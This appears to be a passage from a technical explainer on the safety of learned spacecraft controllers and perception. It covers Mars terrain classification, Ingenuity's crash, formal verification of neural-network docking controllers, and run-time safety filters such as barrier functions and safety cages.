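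Even a perfect score would mean only that the network's labels matched the experts' judgments of how the ground looks. Whether a rover sinks depends on the density, stickiness and friction of the material below the surface, which a camera cannot record. The two soils in Hu and colleagues' simulations had very different strengths, but both would probably count as soil or sand in AI4Mars. In 2005, Opportunity spent about five weeks stuck in a ripple that looked much like others it had crossed. In 2009, Spirit got permanently stuck when its wheels broke through a crust into loose sand.

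Wheel slip would be a more useful label, because the rover can measure it while driving. But planners send rovers over ground they believe is safe, so few measurements come from dangerous ground. A network trained on those measurements could learn that sand is usually harmless, and any route planner that relied on the network's map would make the same error.

Images from one drive overlap, so if engineers split them at random between training and testing, the test set will contain near copies of the training images. A high score is then only weak evidence that the classifier will work at a new site, such as a crater with different rocks. Testing on images from a site or rover left entirely out of training is much better, although it still covers only places that rovers have already visited.

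The four terrain classes in AI4Mars may not be useful on the Moon, where loose, dusty soil covers nearly all of the surface and there is no wind to form sand ripples. A network trained on AI4Mars must still assign each pixel one of these classes. It could correctly label almost everything as soil, but that would not help a rover avoid soft patches. Low sunlight near the poles also creates long black shadows, which may look like dark rocks or hide a crater.

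*Development and Test of Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo based Pose Estimation* (2025) reports that the company Mission Control sent its learned classifier, MoonNet, on ispace's first lunar mission as a technology demonstration. The lander crashed after rejecting its rangefinder's data, so MoonNet never received an image taken on the lunar surface.

### Ingenuity's final flight

Conventional vision systems can also fail over unfamiliar ground. Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter, used one to navigate on Mars. Its software picked out distinctive details in pictures from a downward-facing camera, such as pebbles, and measured how far they moved from one picture to the next. Over flat ground, after correcting for the helicopter's own rotation, its horizontal speed is approximately

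$$v=\frac{h\,\Delta u}{f\,\Delta t}$$

where $h$ is the height, $\Delta u$ is how many pixels a detail moved, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $\Delta t$ is the time between pictures. Without details to follow, there is no $\Delta u$ to measure. The software then depends on motion sensors, whose errors build up. If it misjudged the helicopter's tilt by one degree, for example, the error in its speed would grow by about 0.06 metres per second every second.

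NASA designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground and planned only five flights. By its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, the helicopter had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible details. It had made an emergency landing on the previous flight, so this one was a short vertical hop to help establish its location. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could not find enough details to track.

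JPL and the aircraft company AeroVironment investigated the accident, and NASA published their findings in December 2024. They considered several explanations possible, but thought it most likely that navigation errors caused the helicopter to land with too much sideways speed on the slope of a ripple. It would then have tilted sharply, which overloaded the spinning rotor blades and snapped them.

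Ingenuity's first 71 flights without a crash give a 95 percent upper bound of about 4 percent on the chance of crashing per flight, if the flights are treated as independent tests. That bound did not apply to the 72nd flight, because Ingenuity had moved to terrain its designers had not planned for. The flight data did at least show that the software was running out of details to track. A network that produces heatmaps gives a less obvious warning, because every heatmap has a highest point, even when the image is almost black.

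## Mathematical verification of neural networks

A controller can pass thousands of tests and still fail on an input between two tested ones. A mathematical proof can rule this out because it covers every input in a range. Most proofs about a network $N$ show that for every input $x$ in a set $X$, the output $N(x)$ lies in a set $Y$.

$$\forall x\in X:\quad N(x)\in Y$$

For a docking controller, $X$ might contain every state in which the spacecraft is within a metre of its target and approaching it at more than 0.2 metres per second. $Y$ might contain every command that does not push the spacecraft closer. The proof holds only for the sets that the engineers chose.

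### Bounding the output

Many verification programs work best on networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons are enough to show the main difficulty:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x-1)+\text{ReLU}(2-x),\qquad 1\le x\le 2$$

Neither $x-1$ nor $2-x$ is negative in this range, so $y=(x-1)+(2-x)=1$ for every $x$. The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, passes only the smallest and largest possible values from one step to the next. Both $x-1$ and $2-x$ lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds $y$ between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove, for example, that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The method does not track that both neurons receive the same $x$, so it does not rule out both outputting 1 at once, even though the first does so only when $x=2$ and the second only when $x=1$.

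Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. For $x$ between 1 and 1.5, the first neuron outputs 0 to 0.5 and the second 0.5 to 1, so $y$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half of the range gives the same bounds, so one split is enough for the proof. With $m$ equal pieces, the bounds are $1-1/m$ and $1+1/m$.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs, because cutting each of $d$ inputs into $m$ pieces makes $m^d$ boxes. With 100 pieces per input, a network with one input needs 100 boxes, one with four needs 100 million and one with six needs a trillion. For a camera image with 2.3 million brightness values, even cutting each range in half makes far too many boxes to check.

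Linear bound propagation avoids much of this splitting by carrying a formula in $x$ for each neuron instead of two numbers. In the example, it adds $x-1$ to $2-x$, the $x$ cancels, and the answer is exactly 1. If a neuron's input $z$ can be negative or positive, anywhere from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the program encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

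If $x$ ranges from 0 to 3, both neurons are undecided in this way. Interval arithmetic then bounds the output between 0 and 4, while the lines (with $\alpha=1$) bound it between 1 and 2, which is the true range in this case.

In a larger network, the gaps between each neuron's activation curve and the lines that bound it add up from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose, the verifier can split an input range in two, or treat the "on" and "off" cases of an undecided neuron separately. This is called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best verifiers for single networks combine branch and bound with linear bounds and process many cases in parallel on graphics cards.

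### Searching for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver checks a property by searching for an input that breaks it. Marabou, the solver used for the main docking proofs, writes each neuron's weighted sum as an equation and each ReLU as a choice between two cases: either $z$ is at least zero and the output equals $z$, or $z$ is at most zero and the output is zero. To check that $y$ never exceeds 1.5, it adds the condition $y>1.5$ and searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints.

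Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers can solve quickly. If any combination of cases has a solution, that solution is a counterexample, which engineers can feed to the network to see what happens. If no combination has a solution, no counterexample exists and the proof is complete.

Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. That is about a trillion for 40 neurons and more than $10^{154}$ for 512. Solvers can usually rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

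In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues described Marabou's predecessor in *Reluplex* and tested it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, advised the aircraft to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reported no conflict.

One property required that if an aircraft had just been advised "weak left" and was far above or below the other aircraft, the network would either repeat that advice or report no conflict. The solver found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, so the study is good evidence that a solver can confirm a suspected fault with a specific input, but weaker evidence that it finds faults that testing would miss. The solver proved several other properties, while some checks ran out of time.

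### Following a spacecraft through time

A command that is harmless now can make a collision unavoidable ten seconds later, so a proof about steering has to cover the network and the spacecraft's motion together. Closed-loop reachability analysis does this in steps:

1. Start with a box containing every state in which the spacecraft might begin, with a range for each position and speed.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in the box.
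3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a new box containing every state that these commands could lead to.
4. Check that the new box does not overlap any unsafe states.
5. Repeat until the required time is up or a new box fits inside an earlier one. In the second case, the spacecraft can never leave the boxes already checked, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

Each box is a little too big, and the next step starts from the oversized box. If every step widened the box by an unnecessary 10 percent, it would be 45 times too wide after 40 steps. It would then probably overlap the unsafe states even if the real spacecraft never came near them, and the result would be inconclusive.

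In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. This may have been a real but rare failure, since the runs alone would only limit the failure rate to about 0.3 percent. It may also have arisen because the boxes used in the analysis overestimated the set of states the car could reach.

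Akinwande and colleagues compared six verification programs on 12 standard problems. In one problem, a network controls the orientation of a rotating body described by six state variables, and three of the programs completed a 30-step proof in 2 to 20 seconds. None could complete a 40-step proof for a docking spacecraft that had only four state variables and a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The number of state variables is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a proof will be.

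### Certificates

A certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that the controller always moves the spacecraft to a state with a lower value. Engineers can use it to verify the controller without following the spacecraft step by step. A Lyapunov function decreases until the system reaches its goal, which proves that it will arrive. A barrier function is high on all unsafe states, which proves that the system will never enter them. Engineers can also use barrier functions in flight to filter commands.

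Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined the two kinds. For some numbers $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$, their function has to meet three conditions:

- $V(x)\le\beta$ for every starting state.
- $V(x)\ge\alpha$ for every unsafe state.
- $V(x)-V(f(x,N(x)))\ge\varepsilon$ for every state with $V(x)\le\beta$ that is not yet at the goal, where $f$ gives the next state after the network's command.

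The value of $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and falls at every step, so the spacecraft can never reach the unsafe states, where $V$ is at least $\alpha$. If $V$ has a lowest possible value, it cannot keep falling by $\varepsilon$ forever, so the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal.

The solver only has to check one step from each state, but its conclusion holds for any number of steps. Docking took at least 50 steps on average in Mandal and colleagues' simulations, so a direct proof would have needed about 50 linked copies of the network.

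### Docking controllers with proofs

In the docking task, a 12-kilogram satellite approaches another in two dimensions, using thrusters that can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Its state consists of its position and velocity along each axis. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 2 millimetres per second for every metre of distance to the target. The satellite must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the target without exceeding that limit.

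Mandal and colleagues first tested networks of several sizes in 4,000 simulated approaches each. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but followed the safety rules in only 5 percent of runs. One with two layers of 64 neurons docked and followed the rules in every run. One with two layers of 200 followed them in 92 percent of runs, so a larger network was not always safer.

For the proof, they used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a second network with two layers of 30 neurons as $V$. They trained both networks together until the conditions held at all the training points. Marabou then searched for states where the conditions failed, and the team added points near each failure to the training data. They repeated this until Marabou found no failures.

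A single controller and certificate worked only for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, and in only two of five attempts. A chain of five controllers, each trained to guide the satellite into the region covered by the one before, worked for starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis.

The fastest chain took 5.7 hours, including training, and the average was 7.7 hours. Both figures include only the fastest successful run of each earlier stage, so a team that had to repeat the work would probably need longer.

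This is a strong result because it proves both safety and arrival over unlimited time, but it gives no useful deadline for arrival. The proof required each step to lower $V$ by only one ten-millionth, so if $V$ fell from 1 to 0 at that rate, docking would take 10 million steps. At one step per second, that is almost four months, although the simulated satellites usually arrived in about a minute. A mission would also need a proof that the fuel lasts until docking.

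In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried to prove arrival at the target by $k$-induction, which checks that a property holds within $k$ steps of any state in a region. The benchmark's original network, with two layers of 256 neurons, failed the check. From some starting points it first steered away from the target and turned back only many steps later. The team shrank the layers to 20 neurons and changed the reward to favour direct approaches.

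Mandal and colleagues used Marabou to prove that from any position within 25 metres of the target along each axis, the satellite would get closer or slow down within 12 steps. They had to divide the states into 71 regions, and the checks took about 3.8 hours in total. The proof does not rule out that a satellite could start moving towards its target and then stop making progress, which they left to future work.

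Kresse and colleagues used a different kind of learned controller, which divides the possible states into small cells and gives one fixed command in each. The verifier can look up the command for a cell without bounding any neurons. When a proof fails, their program works backwards to find an earlier command that made an unsafe state unavoidable, then changes the commands in as few cells as it can. They repaired three docking controllers and proved that each would keep the spacecraft safe until it docked. The controller that needed the most changes had 3,309 cells altered, less than 0.001% of its total.

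| Study of docking in a plane | Controller | Period covered | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, certificates | Five networks, each with two layers of 20 neurons | Unlimited | The satellite docks and stays safe |
| Mandal and colleagues, $k$-induction | One network with two layers of 20 neurons | Up to 12 steps | The satellite gets closer or slows down |
| Kresse and colleagues, repair | One fixed command per cell | Until docked | The satellite stays safe |
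| Akinwande and colleagues, reachability | One network with two layers of 256 neurons | 40 steps attempted | Nothing, as no program finished the proof |

### Are these methods practical?

Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formal verification of neural networks is still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, which makes it impractical for complex spacecraft control. In 2025, Hobbs and colleagues had called the docking proof a state-of-the-art achievement that also exposed these limits. Hobbs, the lead author of both papers, has firsthand knowledge of the work because she also co-wrote the companion paper on $k$-induction.

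Researchers who design networks to be easier to verify are more hopeful. Mandal and colleagues reduced the original docking network from 512 neurons to 40, replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs and simplified its inputs. Kresse and colleagues went further and replaced the network's arithmetic with lookup tables. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) examines a milder change, in which a conventional controller handles most of the docking and a network only corrects its output.

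The objection about short time horizons is now weaker than the one about small state spaces, because a certificate can cover unlimited time. The Astrobee network had only 128 neurons in its inner layers, but describing how the robot moves and turns in three dimensions takes 12 numbers. None of the six programs that Akinwande and colleagues compared could complete a proof for a drone with 12 state variables. Kresse and colleagues name larger state spaces as the most important challenge ahead.

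Pointing a satellite is more promising, because it takes only about six numbers to describe a rigid satellite's orientation and rate of turn. A team with such a task could reasonably attempt a proof today if it chose a small network before training.

### What a proof takes for granted

All the docking proofs assume a model of the spacecraft. Mandal and colleagues' certificate covers a satellite with a mass of exactly 12 kilograms, thrusters that deliver exactly the commanded force, and a network that always receives the satellite's true position. If the real satellite weighs 13 kilograms or its camera-based distance estimate is off by 7 centimetres, the proof no longer applies, even if the controller still works.

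Engineers can instead prove a property over a range of values, such as every mass between 11 and 13 kilograms or every position error up to 10 centimetres. Akinwande and colleagues' method can include a limited disturbance at each step. But wider ranges make the boxes bigger and the proof harder to complete, and the ranges are assumptions. As with domain randomisation, the proof does not cover effects that nobody thought of.

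Mandal and colleagues' margin of one ten-millionth is about the size of the rounding error in a 32-bit floating-point number near 1, so the third condition could fail on a flight computer that rounds differently from the verifier. The effect on the satellite would probably be negligible, but a larger margin would make the proof more trustworthy.

The bigger problem for perception is that no specification defines the set $Y$ of correct answers, which a proof needs. Engineers can define a safe landing site by its slope and rock height, but not by its pixels, because the same grey patch could be flat dust or the shaded side of a boulder.

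Researchers often prove a substitute property: that changing every pixel of a particular image by up to, say, 1 percent cannot change the network's answer. Attempting this proof can expose a network that is oversensitive to camera noise. But the proof does not cover a moving shadow, which changes many pixels by far more than 1 percent. And if the network misjudged the original image, the proof shows only that it would misjudge very similar ones too.

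A proof also covers only the code that engineers examine. NASA learned this from the Remote Agent, the conventional planning software on Deep Space One. It ran many tasks at once, and its behaviour could depend on which task acted first. Before launch, NASA researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) report in *Formal Analysis of a Space-Craft Controller Using SPIN* that the model checker found five previously unknown errors in the part that managed these tasks.

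In May 1999, the Remote Agent stopped making progress during its experiment, 96 million kilometres from Earth. One task had checked whether an event had happened, found that it had not, and prepared to wait for it. The event occurred between the check and the wait, so the task missed the signal. This left two tasks waiting for each other. Ground testing had missed the error. It was identical to one of the five that the model checker had found before launch, but it was in a different part of the software, which the researchers had not analysed.

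## Safety limits enforced while the system runs

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can use run-time assurance, in which they verify a smaller mechanism placed between the controller and the thrusters. This mechanism checks each command and changes or replaces any that would break a safety limit. Engineers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the mechanism again, as long as the spacecraft and its safety limits stay the same.

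Most spacecraft already have a simple form of runtime protection. Hobbs and colleagues count safe mode as an example: after a fault, a satellite stops its tasks, charges its batteries using its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. Curiosity's tilt checks similarly stop the rover. Both responses interrupt the mission, whereas newer designs try to correct a bad command and continue.

The mechanism works the same way regardless of where a command comes from. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick acted as the unproved controller. A laser on the moving platform represented a sensitive camera, and the mechanism kept the laser from pointing into a forbidden cone of directions.

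### Switching to a backup controller

A switching design has a monitor that tracks the spacecraft's state, a decision rule and a backup controller that engineers have verified. The rule is

$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{net}} & \text{if } u_{\text{net}} \text{ keeps the state inside } S\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the thrusters and $S$ is a set of safe states. A spacecraft 1 metre from its target and closing at 2 metres per second has not collided yet, but its thrusters may be far too weak to stop it. $S$ can therefore contain only states from which the backup controller can still prevent an accident.

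In an explicit check, engineers work out $S$ before the flight and store it as a formula. The computer then puts the position and speed into the formula, which takes very little time. This works well for simple motion, but the formula is hard to derive for a complicated vehicle, and a cautious formula rules out many harmless states.

An implicit check predicts a trajectory instead. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used one to keep a simulated pendulum upright:

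1. Simulate the network's command for one step of 0.05 seconds.
2. From there, simulate the backup controller for up to 100 steps.
3. If the pendulum tips too far at any point in the simulation, use the backup controller now.

This needs no formula for $S$, but it takes more computation and covers only the simulated period, which was 5 seconds here. For example, a satellite predicted to be safe for 20 seconds could still be on course for a collision after 30 seconds.

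Either kind of check must also look ahead at least as far as the next check. Suppose a spacecraft is 100 metres from its target, closing at 1.99 metres per second, and can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared. It could still stop in time. But if the network speeds it up at the same rate for ten seconds before the next check, it will be closing at 2.19 metres per second with 79 metres left, and would need 120 metres to stop.

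In one example of switching in flight, Astrobee's first docking attempt on the space station failed and the standard controller took over safely, even though nobody could establish what had gone wrong.

### The European safety cage

ECSS writes shared standards for European space agencies and companies. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes a "safety cage", a set of rules that take effect when the system enters a warning zone between normal operation and catastrophe. A rule can either prevent a change (inhibit) or force one (act). For example, if a network controls the pressure in propellant pipes, one rule might block any command that would raise the pressure above the pipes' limit, and another might open a relief valve.

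Engineers start by listing how each function could fail and what would follow. The ECSS handbook gives the example of a network that estimates a lunar lander's height and so determines when the engine fires. Firing too late would probably destroy the lander, while firing too early would waste fuel, which the lander could survive if it had enough to spare. The handbook suggests also calculating the height with a conventional program and comparing the results. If they disagree, the software can check whether the sensor data resemble the network's training data before choosing which result to use.

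When two height measurements disagree, it is hard to know which to use. Always using the lower one makes the lander brake early, which is less dangerous than braking late but can still use up its fuel. Hakuto-R ran out of fuel and crashed after its software used a height that was too low. A third measurement would allow a majority vote, but that would not help if two of the three shared an error.

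The handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second network can add failures. For software whose failure could have critical consequences, it also recommends limiting the hardware that the network and its safety cage share. A safety cage running on the board that kept outputting "bird" in the proton-beam test might have failed at the same time as the network. If the cage had been on a separate board, it could still have blocked a dangerous command.

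ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually let some learned components work without runtime safety limits. That is plausible for a small network that controls where a satellite points, but much less likely for perception, where engineers still have no specification to verify against.

### Correcting a command with a barrier filter

A switching design discards the network's command completely. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. The most common kind in this research uses a barrier function $h$, like those in offline proofs, but with the sign reversed so that $h(x)\ge 0$ marks the safe states. At each moment the filter solves

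$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\lVert u-u_{\text{net}}\rVert^2$$

subject to

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the state, such as the spacecraft's position and speed, and $u$ is a command that the thrusters can carry out.
- $f(x)$ is how the state would change without any command, and $g(x)u$ is the change that the command adds.
- $\nabla h(x)$ is the gradient of $h$, which gives how quickly $h$ changes as each part of the state changes. The whole left side is therefore the rate at which $h$ rises or falls.
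- $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. It sets how fast $h$ may fall.

When $h$ is large, the spacecraft is far from the limit and $h$ can fall quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and cannot fall further, so the spacecraft cannot cross the limit. Each additional safety limit adds an inequality.

### A docking calculation

Consider a spacecraft approaching its target in a straight line, with orbital effects left out. Its distance is $d$, its closing speed is $v$ and its strongest braking is $a=0.02$ metres per second squared. Stopping takes $v^2/2a$ metres, so the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2ad}$. At 100 metres this is

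$$\sqrt{2\times0.02\times100}=2\text{ m/s}$$

The barrier function is the gap between the safe speed and the actual speed, $h=\sqrt{2ad}-v$. If $u$ is the braking command, the filter's condition becomes

$$u-v\sqrt{\frac{a}{2d}}\ge-\alpha(h)$$

The square root is 0.01 per second at 100 metres. With $\alpha(h)=0.02h$, the filter requires the following braking:

| Closing speed at 100 m | $h$ | Least braking allowed |
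|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | −0.010 m/s² (gentle acceleration is allowed) |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.005 m/s² |
| 1.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.014 m/s² |
| 2.0 m/s | 0 | 0.020 m/s² (full braking) |

At 1.5 metres per second, the filter brakes at 0.005 if the network commands no thrust, but leaves the command unchanged if the network commands braking at 0.01. A switching design would not intervene in either case, and would brake fully only when the speed got close to 2 metres per second.

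The calculation never uses the network's weights, which is why the guarantee holds for any network. But it does use the distance, the speed and the strength of the brakes. Suppose the spacecraft is closing at 2 metres per second and its navigation software puts the target 100 metres away when it is really only 90. Full braking then ends in contact at

$$\sqrt{2^2-2\times0.02\times90}\approx0.63\text{ m/s}$$

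That is about three times the 0.2 metres per second allowed at contact in the docking experiments described below. Checking the distance again on the way in does not help if the estimate stays 10 metres too long. Faults in the thrusters or the model can do the same damage:

| What the filter assumes | What is true | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| The target is 100 m away | It is 90 m away | 0.63 m/s |
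| The thrusters brake at 0.02 m/s² | They brake at 0.018 m/s² | 0.63 m/s |
| Braking starts at once | It starts 5 seconds late | 0.63 m/s |

Engineers can allow for such errors with a margin. If the measured distance might be wrong by 10 metres, the filter can subtract 10 metres before calculating the safe speed. At 100 metres this lowers the limit only from 2 to 1.9 metres per second. At 20 metres it lowers the limit from 0.89 to 0.63, and within 10 metres the spacecraft may not approach at all. A fixed 10-metre margin would therefore prevent docking, so the sensors have to become more accurate as the spacecraft gets closer.

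No reasonable safety margin covers a mistake in the data format. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes a learned component that ran on a small satellite without controlling it. After launch, the team found that some measurements, including reaction wheel speeds, were in the wrong columns of the network's input, and that some units differed from those in the simulation. A filter reading the same data would also have used the wrong values, even if its formula were correct.

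Learned vision makes this dependence more serious. If a network estimates distance from camera images, a verified filter is only as reliable as that network. Run-time assurance can therefore protect a spacecraft from bad steering much better than from bad perception, unless the filter also has an independent measurement such as radar.

### How well filters worked in simulation

Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, trained networks to fly a 12-kilogram satellite around another spacecraft and photograph it. Unlike in the drone tests, the network controlled the satellite's orientation as well as its position. A barrier filter enforced nine kinds of limit at once. One required that the satellite be able to coast for 500 seconds without hitting the other spacecraft if its thrusters failed.

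The team trained ten networks with the filter on and ten without it, then tested each network 100 times under its training conditions. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the satellite broke each limit.

| Limit | Trained and tested without the filter | Trained and tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down near the target | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| Coast safely if the thrusters fail | 1.0% | 0 |
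| Keep the camera away from the Sun | 0.5% | 0 |
| Avoid a collision with the target | 0.1% | 0 |
| Maximum speed along each axis | 0 | 0.06–0.08% |
| Maximum temperature | 0 | 0.007% |
| Any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The filter removed the most dangerous violations and left only small ones, which Dunlap and colleagues attribute to conflicts between limits. They consider the speed limits low priority and think breaking them might be acceptable on a real mission.

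The satellite used more fuel with the safety filter. It needed thrust equivalent to a total speed change of 15.9 metres per second, compared with 10.9 without the filter, an increase of 46 percent. Inspections also took about 8 percent longer. It is unclear how much of these increases came from the filter acting during the tests, because the two groups of networks had also learned to behave differently in training. Testing the unfiltered networks with the filter switched on would have separated the two effects.

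The network gave a new command every 10 seconds, but the filter ran every second. The mathematics of a barrier filter assumes continuous correction, so the satellite could have crossed a limit between corrections if the filter had run only every 10 seconds. The simulated filter received exact data, unlike the one that let a satellite get too close in the drone tests.

### Training with the filter switched on

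A filter can also prevent crashes during training, so a simulated satellite spends more time on its task. The risk is that the network learns to depend on the filter for safety. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks to test this, using switching and barrier filters with both explicit and implicit checks. They found that networks sometimes become dependent on the filter.

The docking results below are for networks trained with PPO and one of these designs, a switching filter with an implicit check. Each figure comes from testing ten networks 100 times each. The spacecraft had to arrive within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

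| Docking task | Penalty in training when the filter stepped in? | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, networks trained without a penalty clearly depended on the filter. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it, and also lowered success with the filter on. In three dimensions, the penalised networks did as well without the filter as with it. Whether a network became dependent varied with the random numbers used in its training. Hobbs and colleagues later wrote that networks will become dependent unless the reward discourages it, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

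Even if the filter is always on in flight, a network that relies on it will tend to keep the spacecraft close to its limits, where a 10-metre navigation error does the most damage. If the filter fails, the spacecraft is left with a network that has not learned to fly safely by itself.

The networks that succeeded most consistently when tested with the filter off had been trained without one but penalized for breaking limits. ECSS similarly suggests using the safety cage's limits as a penalty in training. Training with penalties and no filter is a good default for teams that train only in simulation, where crashes do no damage, but a team that trains on real hardware needs the filter from the start.

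Among the filters, explicit switching was best for training. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to its late interventions, which let the network experience a wider variety of situations. This ranking doesn't show which filter is best in flight. When there are many limits, a switching design needs a backup controller that respects all of them, while a barrier filter can search for a single command that does. Hobbs and colleagues use barrier filters for most limits and switching for those they could not write as barrier functions, such as the limit on total fuel used.

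### Fast enough for a space processor?

A filter has to finish its calculation before the spacecraft needs the next command, and space processors are often slow. In Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, the team timed barrier filters on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor. The results for the radiation-tolerant processor, with random commands as input, were:

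| Barrier filter | Typical time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit, predicting 20 seconds in 10-second steps | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Implicit, predicting 20 seconds in 1-second steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete | 4–15 ms | 60,000 ms (stopped by the team) |

The discrete filter calculates the state at the next time step instead of the current rate of change. This suits a filter that runs infrequently, but the optimisation problem is harder, and the computer sometimes could not solve it within a minute. At 2 metres per second, the spacecraft in the docking example would travel 120 metres in that time and hit its target. The team thinks better software could cut these delays, but a mission would still need a rule for what to do when time runs out, such as braking fully.

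The explicit filter typically took 3 to 7 milliseconds on the commercial boards. Dunlap and colleagues estimate that an inspection satellite needs at most ten commands a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each, and conclude that every filter except the discrete one was fast enough on all the boards. However, one run of the explicit filter in their measurements took 148 milliseconds. A single delay that long would hardly matter to a satellite moving at 2 metres per second, but their conclusion should have accounted for it because it concerned the slowest run.

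The radiation-tolerant processor was faster, probably in part because its programs were written in C++ while the commercial boards ran Python. The team did not test a radiation-hardened processor, which is slower but tougher and suits long missions, so the results are encouraging for small satellites in low orbits but are much weaker evidence for a probe to Jupiter.

### Conflicting limits and needless interventions

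Two reasonable limits can conflict. In the simulated inspection, the camera and the solar panels faced the same way. The camera had to stay at least 40 degrees from the Sun, but the panels had to face towards the Sun to charge the battery. If the panels covered 300 square centimetres, the area modelled for one side of the satellite, they could supply the constant 15 watts the satellite used only within about 49 degrees of the Sun. For lasting operation, the camera and panels would therefore have to stay between 40 and about 49 degrees from the Sun, while the satellite also had to point the camera at its target.

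When no command satisfies every limit, the optimisation has no solution. Dunlap and colleagues therefore let the filter break any limit except the collision limit, but penalised violations very heavily, which kept them as small as possible. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limits the filter may break. Hobbs and colleagues proposed an interface that would let operators reorder priorities and switch limits off during a mission. This is useful when a sensor fails, but the filter in use may then differ from the one engineers tested.

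A filter can also intervene when there is no danger. ECSS warns that a cage must be tight enough to stop harmful commands but loose enough to let the learned component do its job. In one of the drone tests, the filter's frequent braking made the satellite miss inspection points. ECSS suggests switching on a docking cage only when the satellite is near its target. This avoids needless interventions farther out, but if the satellite overestimates the distance, the cage may switch on too late.

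Some learned components can give only high-level commands. Whitney and Melville's network chose between drifting, turning the solar panels towards the Sun to charge the batteries, and slowing the reaction wheels. A barrier filter can slightly reduce a thrust, but there is no intermediate command between drifting and charging. If a turn towards the Sun would sweep the camera across it, a safety mechanism limited to the same commands could cancel the turn but not steer the camera around the Sun. However, conventional flight software still controls the motors, so the network has fewer ways to cause harm.

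### A safe fallback

All these mechanisms need a safe fallback for when they reject a command. A small satellite with solar panels on every side may generate enough power even while it tumbles, so if nothing is nearby, it can switch off the network and wait for help. A rover on firm, level ground can usually stop.

A satellite can still collide with another after shutting down its thrusters. In the docking example, the spacecraft would hit its target 50 seconds after shutdown. A better fallback near another satellite is an elliptical path around it that needs no fuel to maintain. In the usual simplified equations, a satellite on such a path returns to its starting point once per orbit and never hits its target. Hobbs and colleagues describe these paths as safe parking orbits, but the satellite still has to be able to reach one.

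A lander has no equivalent, because if its engine stopped 50 metres above the Moon, it would hit the ground about 8 seconds later at nearly 13 metres per second. Hovering for a minute would take as much fuel as changing its speed by 97 metres per second. The only lasting fallback is to land or climb back to orbit, so the backup has to be a complete landing or ascent controller. It also needs enough fuel and reliable measurements of height and speed.

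Switching controllers can also be dangerous. ECSS warns that a spacecraft may pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe one. For example, a lander that tilts sharply to cancel sideways motion may briefly lose radar contact with the ground. Engineers therefore have to test the backup from the awkward positions and speeds a failing network might leave the lander in, as well as from a normal descent. Below some height, even a perfect backup will not have time to recover. A mission could let the network steer only above that height, but the conventional controller would then have to perform the most dangerous part of the landing.

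## Detecting conditions outside the tested range

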